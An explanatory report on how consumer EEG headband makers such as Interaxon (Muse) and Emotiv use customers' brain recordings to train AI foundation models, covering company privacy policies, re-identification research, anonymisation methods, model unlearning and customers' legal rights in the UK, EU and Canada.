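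News coverage is also a poor substitute for a message from the company. A journalist can report that Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of recordings, but only Interaxon can tell a customer whether theirs were included. Even Interaxon may no longer be able to tell, depending on how it separated the recordings from people's accounts.

Muse's own publicity has not changed much. Its *Our story* page, which carried an early Black Friday offer in November 2026, still advertises the company's billion minutes of EEG data. The page mentions AI once, in a statement of company values about "blending AI with biosensing". Readers would not expect a full privacy notice on a page like this, but Muse uses the billion minutes to impress potential buyers without telling them there that their own sleep recordings could be added to the total and used to train a model.

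## How other makers of brain-sensing devices handle recordings

Tom's Hardware reports that several companies, including Interaxon and Emotiv, were building brain foundation models from customers' recordings without initially stating this explicitly in their privacy policies. Neurable and NextSense say they ask customers first, although their policies leave them a lot of freedom with de-identified data.

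### The 57 companies that *Science* reviewed

According to Bradbury, only six of the 57 companies explicitly said they wouldn't sell brain data, and more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to a company that acquired them. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had none.

Fifteen of the 57 companies, about a quarter, had no published policy on the recordings their devices make. The other 42 had a policy that went beyond the website. If "more than two-thirds" refers to all 57 companies, at least 39 allow a transfer to a buyer. That would be nearly all of the 42, unless *Science* also counted general clauses in website policies. A transfer clause has a legitimate use, because a buyer would need customers' accounts to keep an app running, but customers have no say over who buys the company they chose.

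The other 51 companies did not rule out selling brain data, but this does not show that they sell it. A company could also train its own model on every recording it holds without breaking a promise not to sell them.

A count of policies shows what customers could find out before buying and what companies have committed to in writing, but it does not reliably show what companies do. Interaxon's old policy, for example, did not mention the company's AI training. A count also gives a start-up with a few hundred customers the same weight as Interaxon, and companies may borrow each other's wording. The *Privacy Policy* (2019) of Neurosity, which also makes EEG devices, defines personal information partly as data "that could reasonably be linked back to you", the same phrase that appeared in Muse's policy.

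In 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data and technology, bought five consumer devices and set them up. All five required registration, often with a phone number. Their consent requests bundled basic functions with broad permissions to use data, and included implicit consent to secondary uses such as AI training. One company indicated that it might share data with insurers or law enforcement. The sample is small, and the Foundation does not say which device had which terms. The test still shows whether a customer can refuse and still use the product, which a count of policies can miss.

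### The Neurorights Foundation's review of 30 companies

In a 2024 review for the Neurorights Foundation, Genser and colleagues compared the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies with international data protection standards. All 30 companies sold products that anyone could buy online. Eleven replied to the reviewers' enquiries.

The main finding was that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Sixteen companies told customers they could withdraw consent in some circumstances, 14 gave them a right to delete data, and only 12 appeared to offer both. These rights often depended on where the customer lived. Seventeen companies mentioned de-identifying data, but none explained how hard this is with neural data.

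Genser and colleagues reach some of their larger percentages by treating silence as permission. They conclude that 29 companies can share data with third parties, but only 20 said so, and the other nine were unclear. They also estimate that over 85% could sell data in some circumstances, although only two companies implied that they did and 24 did not mention the subject. This estimate is a sensible warning to customers, since nothing in those 24 policies would stop a sale, but it is weak evidence about what the companies do. Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only documents, and they make no claims about the companies' intentions.

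The review states that 60% of companies gave customers no information about how they handled neural data, and Davis Wright Tremaine repeats the figure, but it is slightly too high. Eight of the 30 companies had policies that covered only their websites, and nine mentioned their devices but not neural data, which makes 17, or 57%.

### Why the two reviews do not show a trend

| | Genser and colleagues, 2024 (30 companies) | *Science*, 2026 (57 companies) |
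|---|---|---|
| Say they do not sell the data | 4 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| Say the data can pass to a new owner | 12 (40%) | More than two-thirds |
| Policy covers only the website | 8 (27%) | 11 (19%) |
| No policy at all | 0 | 4 (7%) |

The difference between the two teams' counts may not mean that companies have become much more willing to hand brain data to a buyer. The teams looked at different sets of companies and may have counted different things. Genser and colleagues counted policies that mention transferring customers' data in general, while the published accounts of the *Science* review refer specifically to brain data.

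The larger sample alone could not easily explain the jump. Suppose the 57 companies included all of the earlier 30, with unchanged policies. Twelve of those allowed transfers, so all 27 new companies would have to allow them to reach 39. But four companies in the *Science* review had no policy, and they would have to be among the 27, because all 30 earlier companies had at least a website policy. Some companies must therefore have changed their policies or dropped out of the sample, or the two teams must have used different criteria. The totals aren't enough to tell which, and finding out would require asking the same questions about the same companies again.

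The apparent fall in promises not to sell is too small to interpret. At the 2024 rate, *Science* would have found seven or eight companies making that promise instead of six.

In both reviews, though, about a quarter of companies had no policy that covered their devices. Because the reviews used different samples, this is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't show whether it is getting better or worse.

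### Emotiv's Large Brain Model

Emotiv has sold EEG headsets to researchers and consumers for more than a decade. It reportedly trained its "Large Brain Model" on recordings from people who used its higher-end devices.

As with Muse, people who followed Emotiv's announcements could have known about its AI project. In an open letter, *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Emotiv's chief executive, Le (2025), credited users with helping to build the world's largest EEG dataset and described the foundation model the company was developing from it. Emotiv had also added data on Alzheimer's disease. Hanley and colleagues note that developers often combine medical and commercial recordings in this way.

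Le wrote that Emotiv had given users "the opportunity to share their data", but Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from July 2025, made sharing closer to a condition of use. Anyone who accepted the licence agreement also accepted that Emotiv could use their "non-identifiable" EEG for research and to improve its services. Some of its apps let users opt out, but Emotiv would then restrict the service. The clause does not mention AI training. Emotiv was more open about this in *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, which lists improving its "machine learning models" among the benefits of storing recordings and says that users give explicit consent to the storage.

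Emotiv's July 2025 policy depends on the claim that EEG "does not and cannot identify you" and is therefore not personal information. That is doubtful because, as Bradbury points out, researchers have identified people from their EEG. The policy is also inconsistent, since it gives "submitting EEG Data" as an example of how Emotiv collects protected health information, which it defines as individually identifiable.

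Because of this classification, Emotiv could keep customers' recordings after they deleted their accounts, though it would remove their personal information and destroy the link between them and the recordings. If another company bought Emotiv, the buyer could use personal information only as the policy allowed, but read literally, that limit did not cover EEG.

By then Emotiv had good reason to be careful, because Chile's Supreme Court had ruled against it in August 2023. Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025) calls the ruling a landmark decision. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect mental privacy.

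According to 許, Emotiv changed its terms after the *Science* investigation and now trains models on users' de-identified neural data only if they opt in. The July 2025 policy predates this change, so it cannot confirm the opt-in. Emotiv's *Cookie Policy* (2026), dated 6 August, refers readers to the main privacy policy and a separate policy on consumer health data for the rules on EEG. Emotiv may have begun to treat EEG more cautiously by that summer, but the cookie policy does not mention AI training, so the evidence for the opt-in is still 許's account.

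That account leaves open whether the new rule covers old recordings, whether Emotiv still uses the model it already trained, and whether users who refuse still get a restricted service. If they do, many will agree just to keep the features they paid for.

A new setting in the app would reach the account holder, who may not be the person wearing the headset. A laboratory or an employer may own an expensive headset that many people wear. Under the July 2025 policy, account holders had to promise that they had written consent from any employee, friend or study partner whose information they provided.

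### Neurable and NextSense

Neurable develops EEG technology for headphones and other devices, mainly to measure how well the wearer is concentrating. Its *Privacy Policy* (2024) says, "We will only collect raw EEG data if you opt-in to such collection." Elsewhere on its website, Neurable contrasts this with the opt-out approach of most companies. It says consent is time-limited and promises "to not strip functionality without consent", which presumably means that people who refuse keep the product's features.

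Neurable's opt-in applies only to the raw EEG signal. The company also defines measures of focus calculated from the EEG as brainwave data, and it can collect these without the same opt-in. They reveal much less than a full recording but are still information about a person's brain.

NextSense makes EEG earbuds for sleep. Shure (2025) writes in the summary of the company's *privacy policy* that data sharing is "off by default" and that NextSense will "never sell, share, or use your data without your explicit consent". The full text below the summary, however, allows NextSense to share data with service providers, for legal reasons, or once it has aggregated and anonymised the data. The policy also treats use of the product as agreement to its terms, which most people would not call explicit consent.

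| | Emotiv (July 2025) | Neurable (August 2024) | NextSense (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Company can use EEG for research and improvement | No collection of raw EEG | Sharing off |
| Data without names | Can keep it, use it for research and share it in aggregated form | Can use it and share it for "lawful business purposes" | Can use and share it if aggregated and anonymised |
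| Sale of the company | Can transfer personal information | Can transfer personal information, including in a bankruptcy | Not mentioned |

The middle row matters most for AI training. Once a Neurable customer opts in to raw EEG collection, Neurable's policy allows it to de-identify the recording and then use or share the result without asking again. Neurable promises not to re-identify anyone. NextSense is stricter, requiring data to be both aggregated and anonymised, but it does not explain how it would make a night of EEG anonymous.

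Neither policy mentions training AI models. Neurable can use personal information to "develop new products and services", and NextSense can use it to optimise its algorithms. Either company could easily argue that its wording covers training a brain foundation model. Similarly general wording proved inadequate in Interaxon's case. There is no evidence that Neurable or NextSense has trained such a model on customers' recordings, but customers would have trouble ruling it out from the policies.

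NextSense clearly handles changes to its policy better. It promises to notify customers before a material change takes effect and to ask for consent again if the change affects what they agreed to. Neurable's changes take effect as soon as it posts them, and it treats continued use as acknowledgement.

### Whether opt-in is workable

A company can sell an EEG device without keeping raw EEG for its own purposes. Neurable can give customers a focus score without collecting the signal behind it. In principle, a sleep headband could work similarly. The phone would calculate the sleep stages and upload only the labels unless the customer agreed to more, and the customer would still get a sleep report.

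None of the three companies publishes the share of customers who opt in, so there is no direct evidence on the usual worry, that too few people would agree. But the amount of data Interaxon acknowledges using suggests that even a very low rate could be enough. If the customers who agreed had supplied 1% of its archive, Interaxon would have had about 167,000 hours, more than three times what it used. It could have discarded half of those hours as too noisy and still had more than it used.

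Opt-in would restrict a company much more if it wanted to train on its whole archive. Customers who opt in may also differ from the rest, perhaps being younger or keener on technology, so a model trained only on their recordings could work less well for everyone else. A company could reduce this problem by asking all its customers clearly in the app and testing the model on the groups least likely to agree.

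The scope of the opt-in is a harder problem than the number of people who accept it. Companies generally train on data without names, and Neurable and NextSense reserve some freedom to use that data. If 許's description is accurate, Emotiv's new rule applies to de-identified recordings too, so Emotiv now gives customers a clearer choice about AI training than Neurable or NextSense, which both advertised that they ask first.

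## Whether removing names makes a brain recording anonymous

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training its model but left the EEG in each file unchanged. EEG varies from person to person, and researchers have often matched recordings to the people who made them. Most of these tests involved small groups, and many compared two parts of a single session. A stranger who obtained Interaxon's recordings would therefore have little chance of naming a particular Muse user from the EEG alone. The risk is greater when someone also has named recordings of the same people, as Interaxon presumably does.

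### How someone could match a recording

Re-identification means linking a de-identified recording back to the person it came from. It is possible because some features of a person's EEG are fairly stable. For example, the alpha rhythm peaks at a slightly different frequency in each person, and some skulls weaken the signal more than others. Muse's electrodes also pick up blinks and muscle activity, which *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) says can be distinctive too.

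Someone trying to match Muse recordings would need the de-identified files, a second recording from a person whose name they know, and software to compare the two. The software would clean both recordings and calculate the same features for each, such as the power of every rhythm at every electrode. It would then measure how far apart they are:

distance = √(sum of (feature in recording A − feature in recording B)²)

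Suppose the known person scores 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8 on three features. One nameless recording scores 1.0, −0.4 and 0.9, and another scores −0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their distances from the known person are about 0.24 and 1.99, so the first is the more likely match.

The software also needs a cut-off, because the known person may not be in the collection at all. Without one, it would always pick somebody. Even with one, it makes mistakes. In a test on heart signals, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, re-identified people with 85% accuracy, but their software also matched 15.6% of unknown people to somebody in the collection. (They used ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity in much more detail than Muse's pulse sensor does.)

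Most outsiders would find the named recording the hardest part to get. *EEG without "Brainprint"*, a press release from the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT, warns that the risk becomes critical when someone publishes EEG alongside participants' names. A clinic, a research group or another headset company could also have a named recording of a Muse user.

Interaxon could try to identify customers by comparing the recordings used for training with the new ones they keep adding to their accounts. It may not need to, since its database has some lasting identifier that links each person's sessions. If the company kept a key connecting that identifier to accounts, it could look up the name directly. It has not published how it separated the identifiers from the accounts.

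Other details could narrow the search. The recordings in Interaxon's earlier age-estimation study came with the user's age, sex and continent, and the date. If the company's 500,000 members were spread evenly over 60 ages and two sexes, about 4,200 people would share each combination. It isn't public whether the recordings used for the Foundational Brain Model (FBM) came with the same details.

### Recognising people on another day

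According to Tech Times UK, researchers at Korea University identified people from resting EEG in 2018 with a mean accuracy of 88.4%. With 17 participants, guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. *Challenges and Future Perspectives on Electroencephalogram-Based Biometrics in Person Recognition* cites two systems from other groups that recognised everyone, one among 50 people and the other among 108.

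Results like these can be misleading when the software learns from one part of a session and is tested on another part of the same session. An electrode sitting slightly too far to the left, a poor contact or electrical noise in the room will affect both parts. The software may be relying on these features of the session as much as on the person's brain activity.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Subject Identification and Open-Set Rejection Across Paradigms*, tested identification software on 64-channel recordings from 95 people, first using a later part of the same session and then a separate session.

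Two other studies used sleep recordings from Sleep-EDF, a public collection with two EEG channels, which is closer to what Muse records. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, trained a matcher on recordings that 35 people had made at home. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tried to identify people from the representations that existing EEG foundation models produce. The rows for Tai below cover one of these models, LaBraM.

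| Study | People | EEG | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, same session | 95 | 64 channels, awake | About 98% | About 1% |
| Chen and colleagues, separate session | 95 | 64 channels, awake | 1.9–5.4% | About 1% |
| Fuhrmeister and colleagues | 35 | 2 channels, asleep | 86% | 2.9% |
| Tai | 20 | 16 channels, awake | 76% | 5% |
| Tai | 13 | 2 channels, asleep | 20% | 7.7% |

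The two sleep results differ widely even though both tests used the same collection, most likely because Fuhrmeister and colleagues trained their software specifically to recognise these people, while Tai used a general model that had not been trained for this task. Two channels can therefore be enough to tell a few dozen sleepers apart, at least with software trained to do so. However, Fuhrmeister and colleagues do not describe testing whether software trained on one night could recognise the same people on another. They also acknowledge that noise from the equipment or the home could have made some participants easier to identify.

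The collapse in the results of Chen and colleagues is weak evidence of privacy, because their software was trained on only one session per person and so couldn't identify which features persist from one day to the next. *Extraction of brainprint by means of autoencoder with attention mechanism* cites earlier studies with much smaller drops of 10% to 20% between sessions.

The largest test, by Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, used 6,007 sessions from 345 people who had memorised words while wearing medical-grade EEG caps. The researchers trained the software on 230 people, tuned it on 15 and tested it on the other 100. Because the people in the test were not in the training data, the software had to learn what generally distinguishes one person's EEG from another's.

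The software's equal error rate was 6.7% when the two recordings were a day apart and 14.3% when they were a year apart. This is the error rate at the cut-off where the software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Guessing would give 50%. A person's EEG therefore changes with time, but a year-old recording can still help identify them.

In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) found similar stability in 15 people over 199 days. EEG features varied substantially more between people than between sessions. The features transferred less well between tasks in recordings from a five-channel Emotiv headset, but the researchers call this result provisional because a file error had merged some participants' identities.

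Fallahi and colleagues also reduced their recordings from 93 channels to 14, 7 and 4 to imitate consumer headsets, and the error rose relatively little. This is probably the best evidence that Muse's four channels could be enough to recognize a person. It is still indirect, because the original recordings were of good medical quality, and a headband with dry electrodes that slips during the night would produce more noise.

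A change of device can matter more than the number of channels. The error was about 12.5% when a person's two recordings came from two similar caps, but 39% to 44% when one came from a very different system. Few people in the training data had used both systems, so the software had little data on how they differ. A hospital EEG would probably be a poor reference for finding someone in Interaxon's collection, and a recording from another night with a Muse headband would be much better.

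The best software in this study used a form of contrastive learning, much like the method Interaxon's researchers have described. If the company built the FBM this way, it may already have a fairly good matcher, even though it was trying to build something else.

### From 17 people to 500,000

Accuracy in a small group is a poor guide to a large one because every additional person is another chance for a false match:

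expected false matches = number of other people × false match rate

At the 6.7% error rate for recordings a day apart, a search among 16 other people would produce about one false match. A search among 500,000 would produce about 33,500, or about 71,500 if the recordings were a year apart. The right person would probably be among the matches, but there would be too many false ones to tell who it was. To average one false match in a search that size, the software would need a false match rate of about 0.0002%.

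The FBM's training set probably came from at most 80,000 people. The same calculation for 80,000 people gives about 5,400 false matches. A stricter cut-off would also shorten the list, but it would miss the right person more often.

A matcher could do better with a full night of sleep, which has almost 29,000 seconds of EEG. Fallahi and colleagues normally compared single seconds, and using four seconds instead of one reduced the error by about 40%. But the improvement can't continue at that pace, because the seconds in a session tend to be all close to the person's reference recording or all far from it. If the headband sat badly one night, more hours from that night won't help much.

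Nobody has published a test of this size with EEG. Pernet and colleagues cite one with MRI, in which researchers modelled how well software could match scans with the face removed to photographs. Accuracy was 9.6% with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The last figure is about 260 times better than guessing, but matches that inaccurate would almost never lead to the right name. Accuracy with EEG may be higher or lower, since it is a very different kind of data.

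The best case that the risk is low also comes from the study by Pernet and colleagues. They asked specialists to rate 34 types of brain data for the risk that somebody could name the person and, separately, the risk that somebody could tell the person's data apart from everyone else's. Raw EEG scored 2 out of 5 for naming and 3 for telling apart. The power at each frequency scored 2.5 and 4. Only unaltered MRI and CT scans, which can include a recognisable face, were rated identifiable.

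Their main reason is that very few databases of brain recordings include names. Someone who finds a distinctive EEG usually has nothing to compare it with, whereas photographs of faces are easy to find. The panel members were researchers who use such data and want to share it, so they had some interest in a reassuring answer, but their argument is good. The argument is much weaker for a headband company, which has its own customers' accounts, and for anyone who buys the company or breaks into its servers. The ratings also cover only the brain data, and Pernet and colleagues warn that details such as age can make a person easier to identify.

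Bradbury, Tom's Hardware, 許 and Tech Times UK report no case of anyone re-identifying a Muse user. Nobody appears to have publicly tested whether it can be done. Outsiders can get the recordings only under an agreement with Interaxon, but the company could run the test itself with consenting customers.

### What a recording can reveal without a name

A company can learn something about a person from a recording without finding out who they are. For Muse recordings, the evidence is mainly about sex and age. The recordings differ on average between men and women, and Banville and colleagues could estimate a person's age from a night of sleep, but only roughly.

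Customers enter their age in their profiles, so Interaxon doesn't need to estimate it, but the gap between the estimated and real age may be more revealing. *Brain Age from the Electroencephalogram of Sleep* (2018) describes a similar estimate based on recordings from a hospital sleep laboratory and a large heart study. It suggests that people whose brains look older than their real age may have a different risk of cognitive impairment, neurological or psychiatric disease, and death. But Muse's average error is 7.6 years, so someone whose brain appears ten years too old could easily be healthy and have a bad estimate.

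The evidence on illness comes mostly from clinical and research EEG. Fraunhofer IDMT lists signs of sleep disorders, autism and alcoholism in recordings of people at rest or asleep. *Task Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking* (2026) adds emotional state and mental health. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) reports that researchers have predicted drug use, personality traits and sexual orientation, but its list combines EEG with eye-tracking and heart data, and the headband has no dedicated eye tracker.

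Some medicines also affect sleep EEG. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, reduce deep sleep and increase fast activity. A night's recording could therefore show that someone takes them, though there appears to be no published test of this with Muse.

Brain foundation models could greatly reduce the labelled data needed for such inferences. Hanley and colleagues describe one, BrainWave, that needed only five labelled examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease accurately, and fewer than ten to distinguish children with ADHD from others. If this also works with home recordings, a company could learn the pattern from a few customers whose diagnoses it knew, then look for it in everyone else's recordings.

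Some of the accuracy figures in this field may be too high. Ugail and colleagues point out that researchers often cut each person's EEG into short segments and put some in the training data and others in the test data. The software can then recognise the person and repeat their diagnosis without having learned anything about the illness. Ugail's team demonstrated the problem with recordings from 33 people with major depression and 30 without. The stable personal features that are bad for privacy can therefore also make EEG look better at diagnosis than it is.

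Even an accurate test would often be wrong about the people it flagged. Suppose 1% of users have a condition, and software gives the right answer for 90% of people with it and 90% of people without it. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so about 8% of the people it flagged would have the condition. A doctor would follow up with further tests, but an advertiser or insurer might not, and the other 92% would then suffer from a false inference about their health.

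### Whether altering the recordings would help

A company could go further than deleting names and change the EEG itself. In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026), Sadiq and Toorani of the University of South-Eastern Norway argue that conventional anonymisation often isn't enough for a signal as detailed as EEG, because someone may still be able to link a recording to a person or infer something about them.

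They added random noise to measurements taken from clinical EEG, using a method called differential privacy. It limits how much any one person can affect the published result:

probability of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

The developer chooses ε (epsilon). At ε = 1, including a person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, though some versions of the rule allow a small chance of failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Sadiq and Toorani found that the usefulness of the data depended strongly on the type and amount of noise, which is a particular problem in small datasets. They did not run extensive attacks to see whether the patients could still be re-identified.

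Fuhrmeister and colleagues did run such a test. They trained a transformer to rewrite sleep EEG so that software could still identify the sleep stages but not the sleeper. It learned to minimise this error:

error = a × sleep staging error − b × identification error + c × change in the signal

The minus sign rewards the transformer when the matcher fails, and a, b and c set how much each part counts. The matcher's accuracy fell from 86% to 3.0%, almost exactly the level of guessing, while sleep-staging accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%.

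The researchers then trained a new matcher on the altered recordings, and it identified the sleepers 65% of the time, or 62% with another sleep-staging model. The recordings still contained personal features, but in a form the old matcher had not learned to use. An attacker would have good reason to train a new matcher, so the higher figures are a better measure of the risk.

*Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its method protects a summary of how the EEG channels vary together, but attackers who use other information in the signal can still identify people to a substantial degree. Interaxon has described nothing as thorough as either method. If attackers can still identify people in a small group from deliberately altered EEG, unaltered recordings without names should be at least as easy to match.

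### Whether the trained model can leak recordings

The FBM consists of weights and does not contain files of customers' recordings. At 256 readings a second on four channels, 50,000 hours of EEG amount to about 184 billion readings. Interaxon has not disclosed the size of the FBM, but if it has 380 million weights, like the EEG model ZUNA, there would be about 485 readings for every weight, too many for the model to store the whole collection exactly.

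An EEG model could still memorise a small part of its training data. Language models have sometimes reproduced passages from their training text, and an EEG model might do the same with a recording that was unusual or appeared many times. The research described here has not shown this for an EEG foundation model. Tai checked three of these models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, and found no sign that their representations copied raw recordings.

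Membership inference is a less ambitious attack, meant to determine whether a particular recording was in the training data. Tai's attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.70. The score is the chance that the attack rates a random training example above one that wasn't used in training, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are weak, but the attacks targeted small classifiers trained on top of the foundation models, so they are only limited evidence about recordings used in pretraining. Tai also cites a 2025 study in which membership inference worked against models of heart signals.

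The representations were much less private. Tai could use them to recover information about the power at different frequencies, even for people whose recordings weren't used to train the attack. Tai could also identify people accurately in some cases, with 92% accuracy among 20 people for BIOT, but the attacker needed earlier recordings from the same people for comparison. Adding noise made people harder to identify without removing the frequency information.

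For similar reasons, *BrainCodes* recommends treating such representations as identifiable data. If Interaxon shared them instead of the raw EEG with a research partner or a drug company, the recipient might still be able to recognise someone or infer something about their health.

For now, the stored recordings are a bigger risk than the model, because they contain the full signal and an attacker who has them doesn't need to extract anything from the model's weights.

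### Removing one person from the model

Interaxon can easily delete a customer's file from a server, but it can't find that customer's contribution to a trained model and subtract it. During training, every batch of recordings slightly changes the model's weights, and each change depends on all the earlier ones. The file's effect is therefore spread over millions of weights, none of which belongs to a particular customer.

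The reliable solution is to delete the recordings and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining may be more practical for EEG models than is usually claimed. Training REVE, an EEG model, on about 61,000 hours of recordings took 260 hours on a single AI chip. Interaxon could not reasonably retrain for every deletion request, but if its model is of a similar size, it could collect requests and retrain a few times a year. It would also have to test the new model and rebuild the features that depend on it. Any partner with a copy of the old model would have to replace it.

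A company can make this easier by dividing customers into groups in advance, training a separate model on each group's data and combining the models' outputs. When someone withdraws, the company has to retrain only the model for that person's group. But each model learns from less data and may perform worse.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining the model without the unwanted recordings. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights to undo the effect of those recordings, for example by raising the error on them while keeping it low on everyone else's. The result should behave like a model that was never trained on them, but this isn't guaranteed and is hard to check. If membership inference barely beats guessing before the unlearning, a poor score afterwards is weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

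The effect of removing one customer's recordings from the training data depends on how much that customer recorded. A single 7.6-hour night would be about 0.015% of the data, so the model would probably be almost the same without it. But four frequent users in Interaxon's age-estimation study supplied more than 4,100 hours between them. If all of those hours were in the FBM's training set, they would make up about 8% of it, and hundreds of nights of recordings from one person give a model more opportunity to learn that person's peculiarities.

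Both methods require Interaxon to know which recordings came from the customer who asks. If it kept a link between the training files and people's accounts, it can find those recordings, but they are easier to re-identify. If it destroyed the link, customers have more privacy, but the company may be unable to remove their data from the model when they ask. It could ask the customer for a new recording and search the training files for a match, but that would mean re-identifying the customer.

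## What the law gives a Muse user

Muse users in the UK and the EU can ask Interaxon for a copy of their recordings, have them deleted in many cases and object to some uses. In the United States, a user's rights depend on the state. Most of these laws exempt data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, so users' rights depend largely on whether the recordings could still be linked to them after Interaxon removed names and email addresses. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no lawsuit or regulatory action against Interaxon over the training, so the legal questions have no official answer yet.

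### When UK law covers a recording

Interaxon is in Toronto, but the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there. Interaxon probably does both when it sells a headband to a customer in Leicester and charts their sleep every night.

The law covers personal data, which is information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. EEG data in a named account clearly qualifies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, notes in its *Annex C legal, regulatory and historical context* that the UK GDPR does not define brain data as a separate category, although it treats "mental identity" as an aspect of personal information.

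A recording without a name can still be personal data. If Interaxon kept a key that connects the recording to an account, the recording is only pseudonymised, and the law still protects it. The law stops applying only when the recording is anonymous, meaning that neither the company nor anyone else could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Interaxon has not said whether it could still trace the training files to accounts. If it destroyed the key, it would have a much stronger case that the files are anonymous, though the EEG itself may still help to identify someone.

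Companies may soon have clearer guidance on this. A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) describes draft guidance for research, archiving and statistics. The ICO took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026.

### Health data, consent and new purposes

The UK GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes data about health. A company needs an additional legal justification to use it, such as the person's explicit consent. Brain recordings do not automatically qualify as special category data. The ICO's *Regulatory issues* warns companies not to assume that brain data is health data just because it comes from the body. Elsewhere, the ICO limits special category status to neural information that a company uses for identification or medical purposes.

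On this view, the same night's EEG recording could be ordinary personal data when the app uses it to draw a sleep chart and special category data when Interaxon searches it for early cognitive decline, a use that Muse promoted in June 2025. The ICO has not said how it would classify training a general-purpose model, which falls somewhere between these two uses.

Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as ticking a box next to a sentence about AI training. Accepting a long privacy policy would not normally be enough. For ordinary personal data, Interaxon might not need consent, because it could rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweighed the customer's. It would still have to tell customers what it was doing.

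Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Interaxon's brain model, the FBM, was meant both to improve the sleep report, which is close to the original purpose, and to serve drug companies, which is much further from it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some of these rules. It expressly allows commercial research to count as scientific research if it can reasonably be described as scientific, which gives a company a better argument for reusing old recordings. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026) reports that most of the Act's changes were in force by late April 2026. Interaxon trained the first version of the FBM before March 2025, so the older rules would apply to that version and the current rules to any new model.

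The Act also lets ministers add new types of special category data, according to Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026). Ministers could use this power to add brain data without another Act of Parliament.

There is some public support for doing so. In March 2026, Nesta, a British innovation charity, brought together a jury of 20 members of the public at the ICO's request. Lewis Silkin reports that the jurors were surprised to learn that brain data has no automatic special status, and strongly preferred opt-in to opt-out. One suggested letting people give or refuse consent retroactively, which would suit Interaxon's archive well. Twenty people are too few to represent the country, but unlike most poll respondents, they had the issues explained to them first. The ICO has promised formal guidance on brain data but had apparently not published it by early December.

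### Making a request to a company in Toronto

The customer in Leicester can ask Interaxon for a copy of their personal data. The company normally has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex, and usually cannot charge. Along with the EEG, it must disclose why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. If the processing depends on consent or a contract, the customer can also ask for the data they supplied in a computer-readable format, which could be a way to get the raw EEG.

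A request should ask specifically about recordings without names and about AI training. Interaxon might reply that it can no longer tell which recordings came from the customer. The law does not require a company to keep identifying information just to answer such requests, but the customer can supply details, such as the dates and times of their sessions, that might let Interaxon match those recordings to them again.

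Customers can have their recordings erased if they withdraw the consent that the company relied on, if the company no longer needs the data, or if it used the data unlawfully. The company can refuse if erasure would seriously impair research, but deleting one customer's recordings would rarely do so when a model is trained on 50,000 hours.

If the company relies on legitimate interests, a customer can use the right to object, and the company must stop using the recording unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If the company relies on consent, the customer can withdraw it. Neither step clearly obliges the company to remove the recording's influence from a finished model. That obligation probably depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and researchers have not shown that anyone can extract a recording from the FBM.

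If Interaxon refuses, the customer can complain to the ICO, which can order changes and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The customer can also sue for compensation, but would have to show damage or distress. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a mass claim against Google over iPhone tracking, partly because the claimant did not prove damage to each person. Enforcing a British order or judgment against a company in Toronto could be slow, so a well-written access request is probably the most useful first step.

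### Canada and the EU

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, protects information about an identifiable individual and generally requires consent that the person could reasonably be expected to understand. A new purpose usually requires new consent, and sensitive information usually requires express consent. To use the exception for scholarly research, a company must notify the Privacy Commissioner beforehand and show that asking for consent is impracticable. Interaxon would struggle to use this exception because it had its customers' email addresses and was working with a commercial product in mind.

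The Privacy Commissioner, unlike the ICO, is in the same country as Interaxon, but has weaker powers. The Commissioner can investigate a complaint and publish findings but generally cannot impose a fine for this kind of use. The person who complained can then go to the Federal Court, which can award damages and order the company to change its practices.

A customer in the EU has nearly the same rights as one in Leicester, but the British changes of 2025 don't apply. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may fall outside the law for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, though it remains personal data for the company that holds the key to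 people's identities. A drug company that received pseudonymised Muse recordings might therefore have fewer duties than Interaxon does.

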